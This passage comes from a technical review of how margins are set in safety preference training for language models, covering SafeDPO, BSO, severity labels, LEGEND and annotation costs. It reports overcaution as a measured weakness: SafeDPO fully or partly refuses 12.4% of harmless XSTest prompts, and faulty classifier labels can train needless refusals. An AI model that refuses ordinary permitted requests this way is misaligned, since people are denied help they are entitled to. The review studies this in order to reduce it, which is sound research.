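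Mislabelled pairs are the greater danger. Suppose a rater chose the toxic gas instructions over the refusal by mistake. The definition of a stronger preference in GPT-4.1's prompt gives no consistent answer for this pair, because the discrepancy is large but the chosen response is clearly worse. If the annotator judges by the size of the discrepancy, it will repeatedly rate the pair as stronger, and each time the pair will push the reward model towards the instructions. If it judges by whether the chosen response is better, it will rate the pair as weaker, and the pair will do almost no harm. The prompt should therefore define any pair whose chosen response is less safe than the rejected one as the weaker pair.

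## Turning safety labels into margins

If every response in a dataset is labeled safe or unsafe, whether by people or by a classifier, a simple rule can both reverse the pairs in which only the chosen response is unsafe and set the margin. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to DPO.

### Keep, swap or discard

Kim and colleagues start from pairs in which annotators chose the more helpful response, whether or not it was safe. They keep a pair if the chosen response is safe. If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, they swap the two. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair. The remaining pairs go into the margin loss, with DPO's implicit reward gap:

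loss = −log σ(reward gap − Δ × (u_rejected − u_chosen)).

Here u is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The margin is Δ when a safe response is chosen over an unsafe one, and 0 when both are safe. In the main experiments, Δ is 10. The table shows one pair of each kind, assuming the model already scores the response that ends up as chosen 1 point higher.

| Recorded choice | Rule | Margin | Loss | Push |
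|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous refusal over a lecturing one | Keep | 0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Refusal over toxic gas instructions | Keep | 10 | 9.000 | 1.000 |
| Toxic gas instructions over a refusal | Swap | 10 | 9.000 | 1.000 |
| Full lock-picking guide over general advice | Discard | – | – | – |

A margin of 10 is very large. Kim and colleagues set DPO's drift penalty β to 0.1, so a reward gap of 10 means that the odds of the safe response against the unsafe one have grown by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ since training began. Growth that large is more plausible than it may seem, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, often hundreds of them. With this margin, the gradient weight on a safe-against-unsafe pair stays above 0.95 until the gap reaches 7, where it would be about 0.001 without a margin.

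Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change which model is best in theory. After the swaps, the safe response is preferred in every mixed pair, so the ideal gap is unlimited whatever the margin. As with ensemble margins, the margin can still matter because real training stops early.

### Results with and without the margin

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs, and tested it on about 800 prompts. A cost model, trained to score how harmful a response is, classified 96.9% of the answers as safe, and GPT-4 classified 100% as safe. Safe RLHF, an older and much more complex method that uses reinforcement learning with separate reward and cost models, scored 89.0% with the cost model and 96.6% with GPT-4.

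Most of SafeDPO's safety comes from rearranging the pairs. The share of safe responses stayed high at every margin from 0 to 20, and Kim and colleagues describe the version without a margin as comparable to Safe RLHF. They also added the margin to three versions of ordinary DPO that do no swapping. The table shows the percentage of responses that the cost model classified as safe.

| Training pairs | No margin | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
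|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 38.6 | 43.8 | 49.5 | 51.6 |
| Helpfulness choices, only if the chosen response is safe | 50.5 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 62.1 |
| Safety choices | 76.8 | 86.3 | 90.1 | 93.9 |

SafeDPO uses the same pairs as the filtered helpfulness version, plus the swapped ones. With a margin of 10, the filtered version gave safe answers 62% of the time and SafeDPO 97%, so adding the swapped pairs raised the rate by about 35 points.

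On safety choices, the pairs most like an ordinary safety dataset, the margin cut the share of unsafe responses from 23% to 6%. Helpfulness also rose, from 1.0 to 3.4 on a scale where the starting model scores 0 and DPO on helpfulness choices scores 10. With 800 prompts, sampling error can't explain a change of that size. Kim and colleagues call the gains from the margin modest, which understates this result. They don't include a version with a margin of 10 on every pair, which would show how much of the gain depends on the safety labels.

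Too large a margin makes the model's answers less helpful, as happened at Δ = 50. Kim and colleagues explain that the weight on each update then stays close to 1, so training keeps lowering the probability of the unsafe response, which is known to degrade a model's text.

SafeDPO also refuses too many harmless prompts. The XSTest benchmark has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers to the unsafe prompts, but it fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless ones. DPO trained on safety choices refused only 4% of the harmless prompts, but it answered just 81.5% of the unsafe ones safely. The researchers attribute SafeDPO's excess refusals to their strict exclusion of unsafe responses. They report XSTest results only for the standard margin, so it is unknown how much the margin contributes.

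In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) found the same weakness in models from eight families. Models trained with SafeDPO or plain DPO were very safe, but they refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers than the models they started from. The paper's own method, also called Suan, adds 1 to the gap between the two responses' log probabilities in its loss. This amounts to a negative margin, so pairs that the model already orders correctly lose influence sooner. Cherednichenko and Klypa report safety close to DPO's with fewer needless refusals, but Suan also changes the drift penalty, so the negative margin may not be the reason.

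### A heuristic or a consequence of the objective?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, object that SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic, added to the loss instead of derived from the training objective. They then supply a derivation. Suppose that an unsafe response costs C points of reward:

safety-adjusted reward = helpfulness reward − C × u.

Between a safe response and an unsafe one, the ideal model's implicit reward gap is then the helpfulness gap plus C. Subtracting C recovers the helpfulness gap, and putting that gap into the Bradley-Terry model gives SafeDPO's loss with Δ = C. The margin therefore represents how many points of helpfulness the developer would give up to avoid an unsafe response.

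However, the derivation holds only for pairs in their original helpfulness order, where a pair whose chosen response is the unsafe one gets a margin of −C, which almost removes its influence. Nguyen and colleagues instead swap such pairs and drop those with two unsafe responses, as SafeDPO does, because this imitates a very large C. They then also subtract a moderate C, so the penalty counts twice, and its second use is almost as heuristic as before. Kim and colleagues had already tested, in effect, the loss that the derivation supports when they added the margin to DPO on helpfulness choices. With a margin of 10, almost half the responses were still unsafe.

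The alternative that Nguyen and colleagues propose lets a pair's push exceed the margin loss's limit of 1:

push = (e^((1+λ)z) + e^(−λz)) / 4, where z = margin − reward gap.

λ controls how fast the push grows, and 0.2 worked best. A pair with no margin and a gap of 0 gets the usual push of 0.5. With a margin of 3 and a gap of 1, the push is 2.9, compared with 0.88 under the margin loss. But the main experiments use C = 30, for which the formula gives a mixed pair an initial push of about 10¹⁵. Because the training setup caps the size of each update, the formula, taken literally, would let a single mixed pair leave every same-label pair in its batch with almost no influence on the update.

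Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. In their plots, it is both safer and more helpful than SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on each model, with a smaller lead on Llama. The method is sensitive to its settings, C and λ. Safety fell once C reached 40, and both safety and helpfulness collapsed when λ was 0.6 or higher. The researchers seem to have chosen C and λ using the same benchmark they report results on, and they give no error bars, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

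### Severity levels

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) refines safe/unsafe labels with severity levels for 265,000 questions and answers. GPT-4 recommended labels and explained them, and a team of at least 28 annotators made the final judgments.

The three levels are minor, moderate and severe. Minor harm causes slight discomfort and needs no outside help. Moderate harm may injure or even kill individuals and requires the authorities or professionals to step in. Severe harm targets groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

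A developer could score a safe response as 0 and the levels as 1 to 3, then subtract the chosen response's score from the rejected one's to get the margin. In one example from the dataset, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how (moderate, 2) and the other recommends a lawyer (safe, 0), so the margin would be 2.

No published study appears to have used the difference as a margin. Ji and colleagues used the levels to train a classifier for filtering conversations, but used preferences and binary labels for safety training. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) comes closest, describing a reward model trained to order responses by the severity of their violations, although this order does not determine the size of a margin. The training accounted for most of the model's advantage at picking the safer response, but the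 test pairs came largely from the same procedure as the training pairs.

The levels may also add less than hoped, because they rate the scale of the harm, not how much the response contributes to it. Ji and colleagues' guidelines give a "minor" rating to advice to lure a classmate into an alley and beat him with an iron rod. Two harmful answers to the same request will often concern the same kind of harm and so get the same level, which leaves many pairs with no margin. The difference in levels would still be useful, but mostly for separating refusals of catastrophic requests from refusals of petty ones.

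*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each category of harm its own margin, which adapts during training, because a uniform approach can produce a model that is safe on average but still relatively unsafe in a few categories.

### Differences that labels miss

Binary labels give a margin of 0 when both responses are safe or both are unsafe, as in 82% of Meta's Llama 2 safety pairs. On their conference poster, Kim and colleagues imagine an upset user who might do something bad. One safe response just declines to help, and another declines to support harm but offers help with coping. The second is clearly better for this user, but the margin is 0 because both are labeled safe.

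Severity levels also miss differences in safety within each level. In another of Ji and colleagues' examples, two responses explain how to break into a government database. Both count as severe, so the margin would be 0, yet the annotators judged one safer. Under the guidelines, responses at the same level can still differ in safety.

SafeDPO discards such pairs. That is reasonable for a chatbot that should never produce either response, but less so for a reward model, which may have to evaluate many bad responses early in reinforcement learning and should score vague advice higher than a working plan.

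### When the classifier is wrong

A classifier can label a dataset without human raters, but its errors affect which pairs get a large margin. In 2024, Ji and colleagues published error rates for several classifiers on their data. Their own classifier caught 94% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 7.7% of safe ones. Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 87% and wrongly flagged 10.7%. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 5%, probably because it covered a narrower range of harms. Newer classifiers may do better.

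These error rates seem more serious when applied to pairs. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in the same proportions as Meta's, with 180 mixed pairs, 470 with two safe responses and 350 with two unsafe ones. The table shows which pairs would get a margin under SafeDPO's rule if the classifier's errors on the two responses were independent.

| Pairs that get a margin | Ji and colleagues' classifier | Llama Guard 2 |
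|---|---|---|
| Mixed, in the right order | 156 | 140 |
| Mixed, in the wrong order | 1 | 3 |
| Both really safe | 66 | 90 |
| Both really unsafe | 39 | 79 |
| Share of margins that are wrong | 41% | 55% |

A single mistake is enough to create a false margin, and most pairs have no real difference in label. The true shares would probably be lower, because a classifier that misjudges a topic may mislabel both responses in the same way, which creates no margin.

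When both responses are actually safe, a false margin can teach the model to refuse needlessly. If the classifier flags a helpful answer about killing a video game character but labels a refusal safe, the rule makes the refusal the chosen response, and training pushes the model towards it at nearly full strength. When both are actually unsafe, the model learns to produce the harmful response that the classifier missed. The large margin also keeps reinforcing the error after the model has learned it. Once the model scores the wrong response 5 points higher, the push is 0.007 without a margin and 0.993 with a margin of 10.

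Severity margins would be less reliable still. Ji and colleagues' classifier assigned the correct level to only 47% of minor cases and 64% of severe ones. It caught 94% of unsafe responses overall, so it must have recognised most of the misclassified cases as unsafe but given them the wrong level.

Some disagreements over safety labels reflect different policies rather than labeling errors. When *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a stricter policy to PKU-SafeRLHF, labels flipped mainly on borderline responses that gave harm-relevant facts in a neutral tone. Kim and colleagues' two judges also disagreed on at least 8% of the responses from the model trained with DPO on safety choices, since GPT-4 counted 83.8% as safe and the cost model 75.7%. Under a fixed margin, changing the label of one such borderline response can move its pair's margin from 0 to 10.

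Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits any errors in the labels, and *CompassDPO* (2026) describes DPO safety training in general as sensitive to imperfect supervision. A simple precaution, which none of these studies tests, is to use the classifier's probabilities instead of its verdicts:

margin = Δ × (probability that the rejected response is unsafe − probability that the chosen one is).

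With Δ = 10, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give a margin of 9.6, while 0.55 and 0.45 give a margin of 1. Confident mistakes would still produce large margins. The developer should also require high confidence before swapping a pair, because a wrong swap reverses what the model learns even when the margin is small.

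## How closely automatic margins match human judgments

A margin can raise a reward model's accuracy without matching people's judgments of how much safer one response is than another. In an appendix to the LEGEND paper, Feng and colleagues compared automatic margins with human ones. They drew 100 random pairs from Harmless and 100 from Safe-RLHF. Three people rated each chosen response as "negligibly better / unsure", "slightly better" or "distinctly superior" relative to the rejected one, and their votes decided the final label. GPT-4 rated the same pairs.

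For the comparison, the researchers sorted LEGEND's projections into three bins of equal size, one per level, and did the same with the average reward gaps from a three-model ensemble. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs received each level. These counts are totals calculated from the paper's published comparisons.

| Source of the level | Harmless, negligibly | Harmless, slightly | Harmless, distinctly | Safe-RLHF, negligibly | Safe-RLHF, slightly | Safe-RLHF, distinctly |
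|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 50 | 26 | 24 | 59 | 19 | 22 |
| LEGEND | 37 | 33 | 30 | 44 | 26 | 30 |
| Ensemble of three | 38 | 29 | 33 | 36 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 21 | 23 | 56 |

LEGEND gave the same level as the humans for 47% of the Harmless pairs and 46% of the Safe-RLHF pairs. The ensemble matched them for 29% and 30%. Feng and colleagues conclude that reading margins from activations is promising but could be improved.

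They do not mention that a program that always answered "negligibly better" would have matched the humans on 50% and 59% of the pairs, more than either method did. Such a program would be useless as an annotator because its answers would not show which pairs differ most. The raw agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of margin quality.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this problem:

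kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two sets of labels would match if they were unrelated but each level kept its share. For LEGEND on Harmless, it is

0.37 × 0.50 + 0.33 × 0.26 + 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.343,

so kappa is (0.47 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343), or 0.19. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The "right order" columns in the next table give a second measure, which depends less on how often a method uses each level. They show how often the method gave a higher level to a pair that the raters called "distinctly superior" than to one they called "negligibly better", counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 50%.

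| Method | Harmless, agreement | Harmless, kappa | Harmless, right order | Safe-RLHF, agreement | Safe-RLHF, kappa | Safe-RLHF, right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGEND | 47% | 0.19 | 59% | 46% | 0.14 | 59% |
| Ensemble of three | 29% | −0.08 | 30% | 30% | −0.07 | 39% |
| Always "negligibly better" | 50% | 0 | 50% | 59% | 0 | 50% |

LEGEND's margins seem to only weakly reflect how strongly people prefer a response. With 100 pairs, each kappa has a standard error of 0.07 to 0.08, so LEGEND's agreement with raters on Harmless is probably real, but its agreement on Safe-RLHF could be due to chance. Raters often disagreed with its largest margins. Of the 30 Harmless pairs in LEGEND's top bin, they called 11 "distinctly superior" and 14 "negligibly better". On Safe-RLHF, the figures were 8 and 15.

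On Harmless, the ensemble ordered the pairs backwards. It put 17 of the 24 pairs that raters called "distinctly superior" in its lowest bin, where chance would have put about 9, and that difference is too large to be luck.

Mislabelled pairs may be the reason. Raters had to judge how much better the chosen response was, but the top level was described as one response surpassing the other, without specifying which. The scale also had no level for a better rejected response. A rater who found the rejected response far safer might still have picked "distinctly superior", while the ensemble would have given the pair a large negative gap and so the lowest level. The table would then show a disagreement even though the rater and the ensemble agreed about the two responses. The same flaw could have lowered LEGEND's score. Feng and colleagues could test this with a blind comparison on a two-way scale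 like Nvidia's.

### What equal-sized bins do to agreement

Part of the disagreement comes from the binning. Equal-sized bins put a third of the pairs at each level, but the raters put half or more at the lowest. If LEGEND ranked the 100 Harmless pairs exactly as the raters did, the lowest third would all be correct, but the middle third would be half "negligibly better" pairs and half "slightly better" ones, and the remaining "slightly better" pairs would land in the top third with the 24 "distinctly superior" ones. The highest possible agreement would therefore be 33 + 17 + 24 = 74%. On Safe-RLHF, the limit would be 63%. In these samples, LEGEND's lowest bin held more than a third of the pairs, which raised the limits to 81% on Harmless and 77% on Safe-RLHF.

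These limits are far above 47% and 46%, so most of the disagreement must come from the ranking itself or from the human labels. A developer could remove the limit with little work by rating a small sample by hand and setting the cutoffs to match. For example, if people call half the pairs near-ties, the half with the lowest projections would get the lowest level.

### GPT-4 and newer models

GPT-4 labelled 91 of the 100 Harmless pairs "distinctly superior", while the raters gave 24 pairs that label. Given the totals, GPT-4 could have matched the raters on at most 5 + 4 + 24 = 33% of the pairs. On Safe-RLHF, the limit is 62%. Actual agreement may be lower, but Feng and colleagues publish no direct comparison between GPT-4 and the raters. They also told GPT-4 in the prompt which response was chosen, and this may have made it more likely to report a large difference.

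GPT-4 dates from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated this test on safety pairs with a current model. The closest recent studies cover other subjects, and several suggest that language models still exaggerate differences. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, DeepSeek v4-Pro's scores correlated strongly with human scores. But the model rated the best answers too high and the worst too low, and the paper attributes part of the strong correlation to this wider spread. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 compared pairs of chatbot responses and rated only 4.25% of the single-turn pairs as ties. It often picked a winner where people saw none, including when both responses were poor.

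If automatic margins are too large but rank the pairs correctly, a developer can easily correct them by dividing every margin by a constant or sorting the margins into bins. Neither method would have helped with GPT-4's labels on Harmless, because GPT-4 gave 91 of the pairs the same level.

A model's confidence is no better as a measure of preference strength. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models decide which of two texts was more relevant to a search query, showing each pair in both orders. The models were almost equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. In about 75% of the pairs where swapping the order reversed the verdict, confidence exceeded 0.95 both times. A margin based on that confidence would have been large both times but favored opposite texts.

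*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found closer agreement with human ratings. It compared 240 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale on sentiment and toxicity, which is the closest of these subjects to safety. Only 7% of the combinations differed from human ratings by more than 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and finer scales did slightly better than coarse ones. However, these differences appear to be averages over many sentences, so errors on individual sentences could cancel out, which can't happen with a margin for a single pair.

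For 400 pairs of replies to people with dementia, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) subtracted one reply's score from the other's, as a developer would to get a margin, and counted small differences as ties. The resulting labels matched the majority of three human raters 81.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. This kappa measures agreement about which response is better. LEGEND's study had already specified the better response, so it only addressed the harder question of how much better that response was.

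Using several models doesn't necessarily improve agreement with human labels. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, a majority vote of eight models matched the human label of A, B or tie only about half the time. A single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences did better than the eight together.

Agreement rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how many pairs of similar quality each study includes. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with humans both depend on the difference in quality between the two responses.

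### Two methods that rank the pairs differently

Feng and colleagues also compared the methods with each other, using the Spearman correlation between their margins across each full training set.

| Margins compared | Harmless | Safe-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| LEGEND and the ensemble of three | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| LEGEND with a 7B and with a 13B annotator | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| One reward model and the ensemble of three | 0.98 | 0.95 |

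LEGEND and the ensemble barely agree on which pairs have the strongest preferences, yet both raise reward-model accuracy by one or two points on average. Feng and colleagues suggest that the two methods use different criteria and might complement each other.

They also present the high correlations in the last row as a sign of consistency. Assuming that the ensemble includes the single model it is compared with, some of that correlation is automatic, since even three unrelated models would give about 0.58. A value of 0.98 implies that any two of the models correlate at about 0.94, so the second and third added almost no new information. Consistency is also weak evidence of agreement with human raters, since the ensemble's margins were stable but matched the raters no better than chance.

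Such different margins could both help in at least three ways. First, each may contain different useful information. For example, the ensemble's negative gaps reduce the influence of mislabelled pairs, while LEGEND gives more weight to refusals. If this explanation is right, combining the two should work better than using either alone.

Alternatively, the size of a margin may matter more than its accuracy, so that any moderate positive margin would help. Some earlier results suggest this. Chittepu and colleagues' constant margin improved their chatbot's win rate, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that random strength rankings raised accuracy on held-out pairs. LEGEND performed worse without its projection step, which is some evidence against this explanation, although removing the step probably also changed the size of the margins.

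Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments with artificial data suggest that incorrect preference strengths can make a model less accurate. They trained small networks on generated datasets of 50 comparisons with known preference strengths and averaged the results over 100 datasets. When the choices contained no noise, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model was right on 77.7% of new pairs. A model that also learned from simulated strength signals reached 82.1%, but only 69.0% when those signals were shuffled. However, strength information probably matters more with 50 pairs than with 12,000.

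The gains may also be partly due to chance. If two reward models rank 10% of the 662 test pairs in Harmless differently, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.2 points, roughly the size of the average gain from either method.

### Separating size from accuracy

A developer could separate these explanations by giving every method the same set of margins, such as LEGEND's ten values from 0.1 to 1, and varying only which pairs get them. Five reward models would train with the margins assigned in LEGEND's order, the ensemble's order, human raters' order, a random order and the reverse of the human order. If only size matters, all five should improve equally on a model trained without margins. If accuracy matters, the human order should do best and the reversed one worst. Extra runs with the same margin on every pair, at several sizes, would measure the effect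 of size alone.

The test would need far more data than the LEGEND experiments used. If the models disagree on 10% of pairs, detecting a one-point difference takes about 4,000 test pairs. Each version also needs several training runs.

It should also measure more than accuracy, because a reward model that learned exactly how much safer each response is could be no more accurate than one that learned only the order. Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted reward gaps, ignoring which response is ahead. On the artificial data above, it was 0.53 for the Bradley-Terry model, 0.67 with the strength signals and 0.27 with shuffled ones. Real datasets have no true reward gaps, so a developer would have to use human levels instead.

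### How reliable the human levels are

The levels that human raters assigned in LEGEND's study are a doubtful standard for safety margins. The written criteria were harmlessness, relevance, clarity, completeness and appropriate tone, and most of these have little to do with safety. If the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one gives instructions for making a toxic gas, the refusal is less harmful, but the instructions may be more complete. A rater who weighed all five criteria could reasonably call the refusal only "slightly better". LEGEND's margins could therefore measure safety perfectly and still differ from the raters' levels.

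Feng and colleagues also don't report how often the three raters agreed with one another, which makes 47% hard to interpret. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study of persuasive arguments, two people agreed on the better argument only 56% of the time, so a language model did well by agreeing with the majority 72% of the time. LEGEND's 47% would be respectable if its raters had agreed with one another on only 50% of the levels, but poor if they had agreed on 80%.

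*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the automatic annotator matches the remaining raters at least as well as the omitted rater does. The same procedure would work for margins, but with only three raters the result would be coarse, because the annotator could pass against only zero, one, two or three of them.

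People are also inconsistent with themselves, particularly about slight preferences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past questions and judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs they had first called "much better" (74%), but in only 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (59%). The researchers considered the slight preferences too unstable to use when testing their reward model.

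The gap between 74% and 59% has a standard error of about 11 points, so the study is too small to establish it firmly. Some of the changed answers may also have moved to "about the same" instead of reversing. Still, the result fits the common finding that people are least reliable on close pairs. It does not show how often a "slightly better" rating became "much better", which matters most for margins.

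Some graded judgments are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in the reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Similarity may be easier to judge than preference, but the result suggests people can use a graded scale consistently when the question is specific. Asking annotators how much more usable the dangerous information is in one response may therefore work better than asking how much better the other response is.

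Inconsistent choices don't necessarily mean that a preference is weak, either. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which some prompts produce noisier choices than others:

P(chosen response preferred) = σ(reward gap / noise).

A reward gap of 2 with a noise of 2 gives the same 73% preference rate as a gap of 1 with a noise of 1, so we cannot tell the two cases apart from choices alone. For example, if a request is ambiguous, raters may disagree often even though the difference between the responses is large.

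*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) measures preference strength by raters' willingness to pay instead of by levels. The amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than the Bradley-Terry model assumes, with fewer extreme values. Money gives all raters the same unit, but the same amount may matter more to one rater than to another. Willingness to pay also seems poorly suited to safety data, because toxic gas instructions may harm someone other than the rater naming the price.

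### Response time as a signal of strength

Raters also reveal how strong a preference is through the time they take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. In its simplest form, a preference of strength r gives

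P(better response chosen) = σ(2r)

average decision time = tanh(r) / r,

where tanh(r) rises from 0 towards 1 as r grows. The table uses arbitrary units of time.

| Strength r | Better response chosen | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

As preference strength rises from 2 to 4, choices barely change, but decision time falls by about half. Response times could therefore show which of two clear preferences is stronger, which chosen and rejected labels can hardly do. Sawarni and colleagues found that adding response times improved reward learning on synthetic data and in an image-preference task. They did not test text, and they note that the time people need before they start deciding may depend on the text.

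Kaufmann and colleagues tried using response times to estimate preference strength for the text responses in MultiPref. They compared times only within the same annotator and among pairs of similar length, because some people read faster and some texts are longer. Response times still worked poorly, and annotators' stated preference strengths were more useful. The researchers suspect the recorded times were misleading because they included time spent writing justifications and answering other questions.

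Safety pairs would probably cause further problems for margins based on response times. A rater may spend minutes reading a page of weapon-making instructions and then instantly prefer a two-sentence refusal, and disturbing material may slow raters down for reasons unrelated to the choice. A developer would have to record decision time separately from reading time. HH-RLHF contains only the text of the chosen and rejected conversations, so developers can't use response times to set margins for its existing pairs.

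## What annotating 12,254 pairs costs by each method

Having three human raters assign margins to the 12,254 training pairs in Harmless would cost about $7,350. A cheap language model could do it for under a dollar. Neither figure includes the developer's time or the cost of checking the margins, which can exceed the cost of producing them.

### Human raters

To compare LEGEND with human judgment, Feng and colleagues had three people each rate 200 pairs. This took about four hours and cost around $40 per person, or $10 an hour. Each pair therefore took 1.2 minutes and cost 20 cents. At that rate, annotating the 12,254 pairs in Harmless would take one rater 245 hours and cost $2,450. Using three raters, so that their votes could settle disagreements, would take 735 hours in total and cost $7,350.

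Both rates are probably low for careful work. In 1.2 minutes, a rater had to read a request and two responses and weigh five criteria. If raters took two minutes a pair and earned $20 an hour, having three of them annotate every pair would cost about $24,500.

These costs are for adding margins to a finished dataset. A developer who is still collecting preferences can ask raters for the margin level when they choose a response, as Meta did for Llama 2. If the extra question takes ten seconds, three raters per pair would need only about 102 more hours in total, or $1,020 at $10 an hour.

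### Reward models and activations

Feng and colleagues timed LEGEND and the reward-model ensembles on the same machine with four A6000 GPUs. LEGEND took 23 minutes on Harmless, including finding the safety direction. Training one reward model and scoring the pairs with it took 25 minutes for Pythia 410M and 92 minutes for Llama 2 7B. An ensemble of three took 75 minutes with Pythia 410M and 276 minutes with Llama 2 7B.

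The paper's claim of an 11-fold reduction in annotation time holds only against three copies of Llama 2 7B, the slowest ensemble tested. They took 12 times as long as LEGEND, or 11 times longer. Three copies of Pythia 410M took 3.3 times as long as LEGEND, and a single copy took two minutes more.

The reported times for two and three models are exact multiples of the time for one, so the researchers probably timed one model and multiplied. Multiplying by ten for the original ensemble of ten models gives 4.2 hours with Pythia 410M and 15.3 hours with Llama 2 7B, 11 to 40 times as long as LEGEND takes.

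If an A6000 rents for $1 an hour, LEGEND's 23 minutes on four GPUs, or about 1.5 GPU-hours, would cost $1.53. Annotating with three large reward models would cost $18, and with ten, $61. Rental prices vary, but even at $3 an hour, using ten large models would cost $184, a fortieth of the price of three human raters.

On a dataset of this size, LEGEND saves at most $17 compared with three reward models. But if costs grew in proportion to the number of pairs, a million pairs would cost about $125 with LEGEND, $1,500 with three large reward models and $5,000 with ten.

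LEGEND's 23 minutes do not seem to include fine-tuning the annotator on Alpaca, which a developer would have to do once. Feng and colleagues have published their annotators and their margins for Harmless, both under a licence that forbids commercial use. The original ten-model scores are also public for most of HH-RLHF's training pairs. Anyone who only wants margins for Harmless may be able to download them for free, so the estimates here are more useful for a new dataset of similar size.

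LRHP combines human and automatic annotation by predicting margins from about 3,000 hand-rated pairs. At 20 cents a pair, the ratings would cost $600. The first stage of training took over 36 hours on eight GPUs, which would add at least $288 at $1 per GPU-hour. The total of at least $888 is well below the price of having one person rate the whole dataset, but far above the price of LEGEND.

### Language models

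Providers charge by the token, with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes:

cost = requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed its leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices as Fable, and in September OpenAI's cheap GPT-6 Luna cost the same as Haiku. The estimates below use Anthropic's batch prices, which are half the standard prices for requests that can wait, because annotation is rarely urgent.

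The token counts here are estimates. The three Harmless pairs that Feng and colleagues print average about 80 words, including the request, or a little over 100 tokens. Three pairs are a small sample, so 200 tokens per pair is a safer allowance. Their instructions to GPT-4, including the criteria and the rating scale, add roughly 400 tokens. If the model replies with only a rating, 10 output tokens are enough.

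Each request to the leading model then costs

600 × $4 / 1,000,000 + 10 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.0026,

and labelling every pair once costs $32. The cheap model's prices are an eightieth of the leading model's, so it would do the job for 40 cents. Asking in both response orders doubles these figures to $64 and 80 cents.

Comparing two preferences requires a longer prompt because the model reads two pairs. The instructions and worked example that Chittepu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 come to about 600 tokens, which brings the total to 1,000 input tokens per comparison. With two comparisons for each pair in the dataset, the leading model would cost $103 and the cheap one $1.29. A developer can save money by stopping the output after the verdict, since the model writes the explanation afterward and it can't affect the verdict.

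The developer also pays for unusable comparisons. If 7.9% were ties, as with GPT-4.1, about 1,900 of the 24,508 comparisons would be wasted. Iterative sampling would need roughly 20 comparisons per pair on average to find weaker partners at random, which would cost about $1,030 for the whole dataset with the leading model. Reusing the results of earlier comparisons would reduce the cost.

Training on comparisons takes longer too. In Chittepu and colleagues' main experiment, training took twice as many updates as ordinary DPO, and each update took 1.24 times as long. Training time on four A100 GPUs rose from 8.4 to 20.7 hours for about 60,000 pairs. Scaled to 12,254 pairs, the increase is about 10 GPU-hours, although Harmless's shorter responses would probably reduce it. With a cheap annotator, this extra training would cost more than the labels.

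Reasoning could change the estimates more than any other assumption. If the leading model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each rating, the batch price of a single level would rise from $32 to $154.

Prices also change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens. Two months later, GPT-6 Luna cost half that. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Without a batch discount, labeling Harmless once with that model would have cost $228, compared with $64 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

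### Batch averages and safety labels

The batch-average margin adds almost nothing to the cost of training, which already calculates every reward gap.

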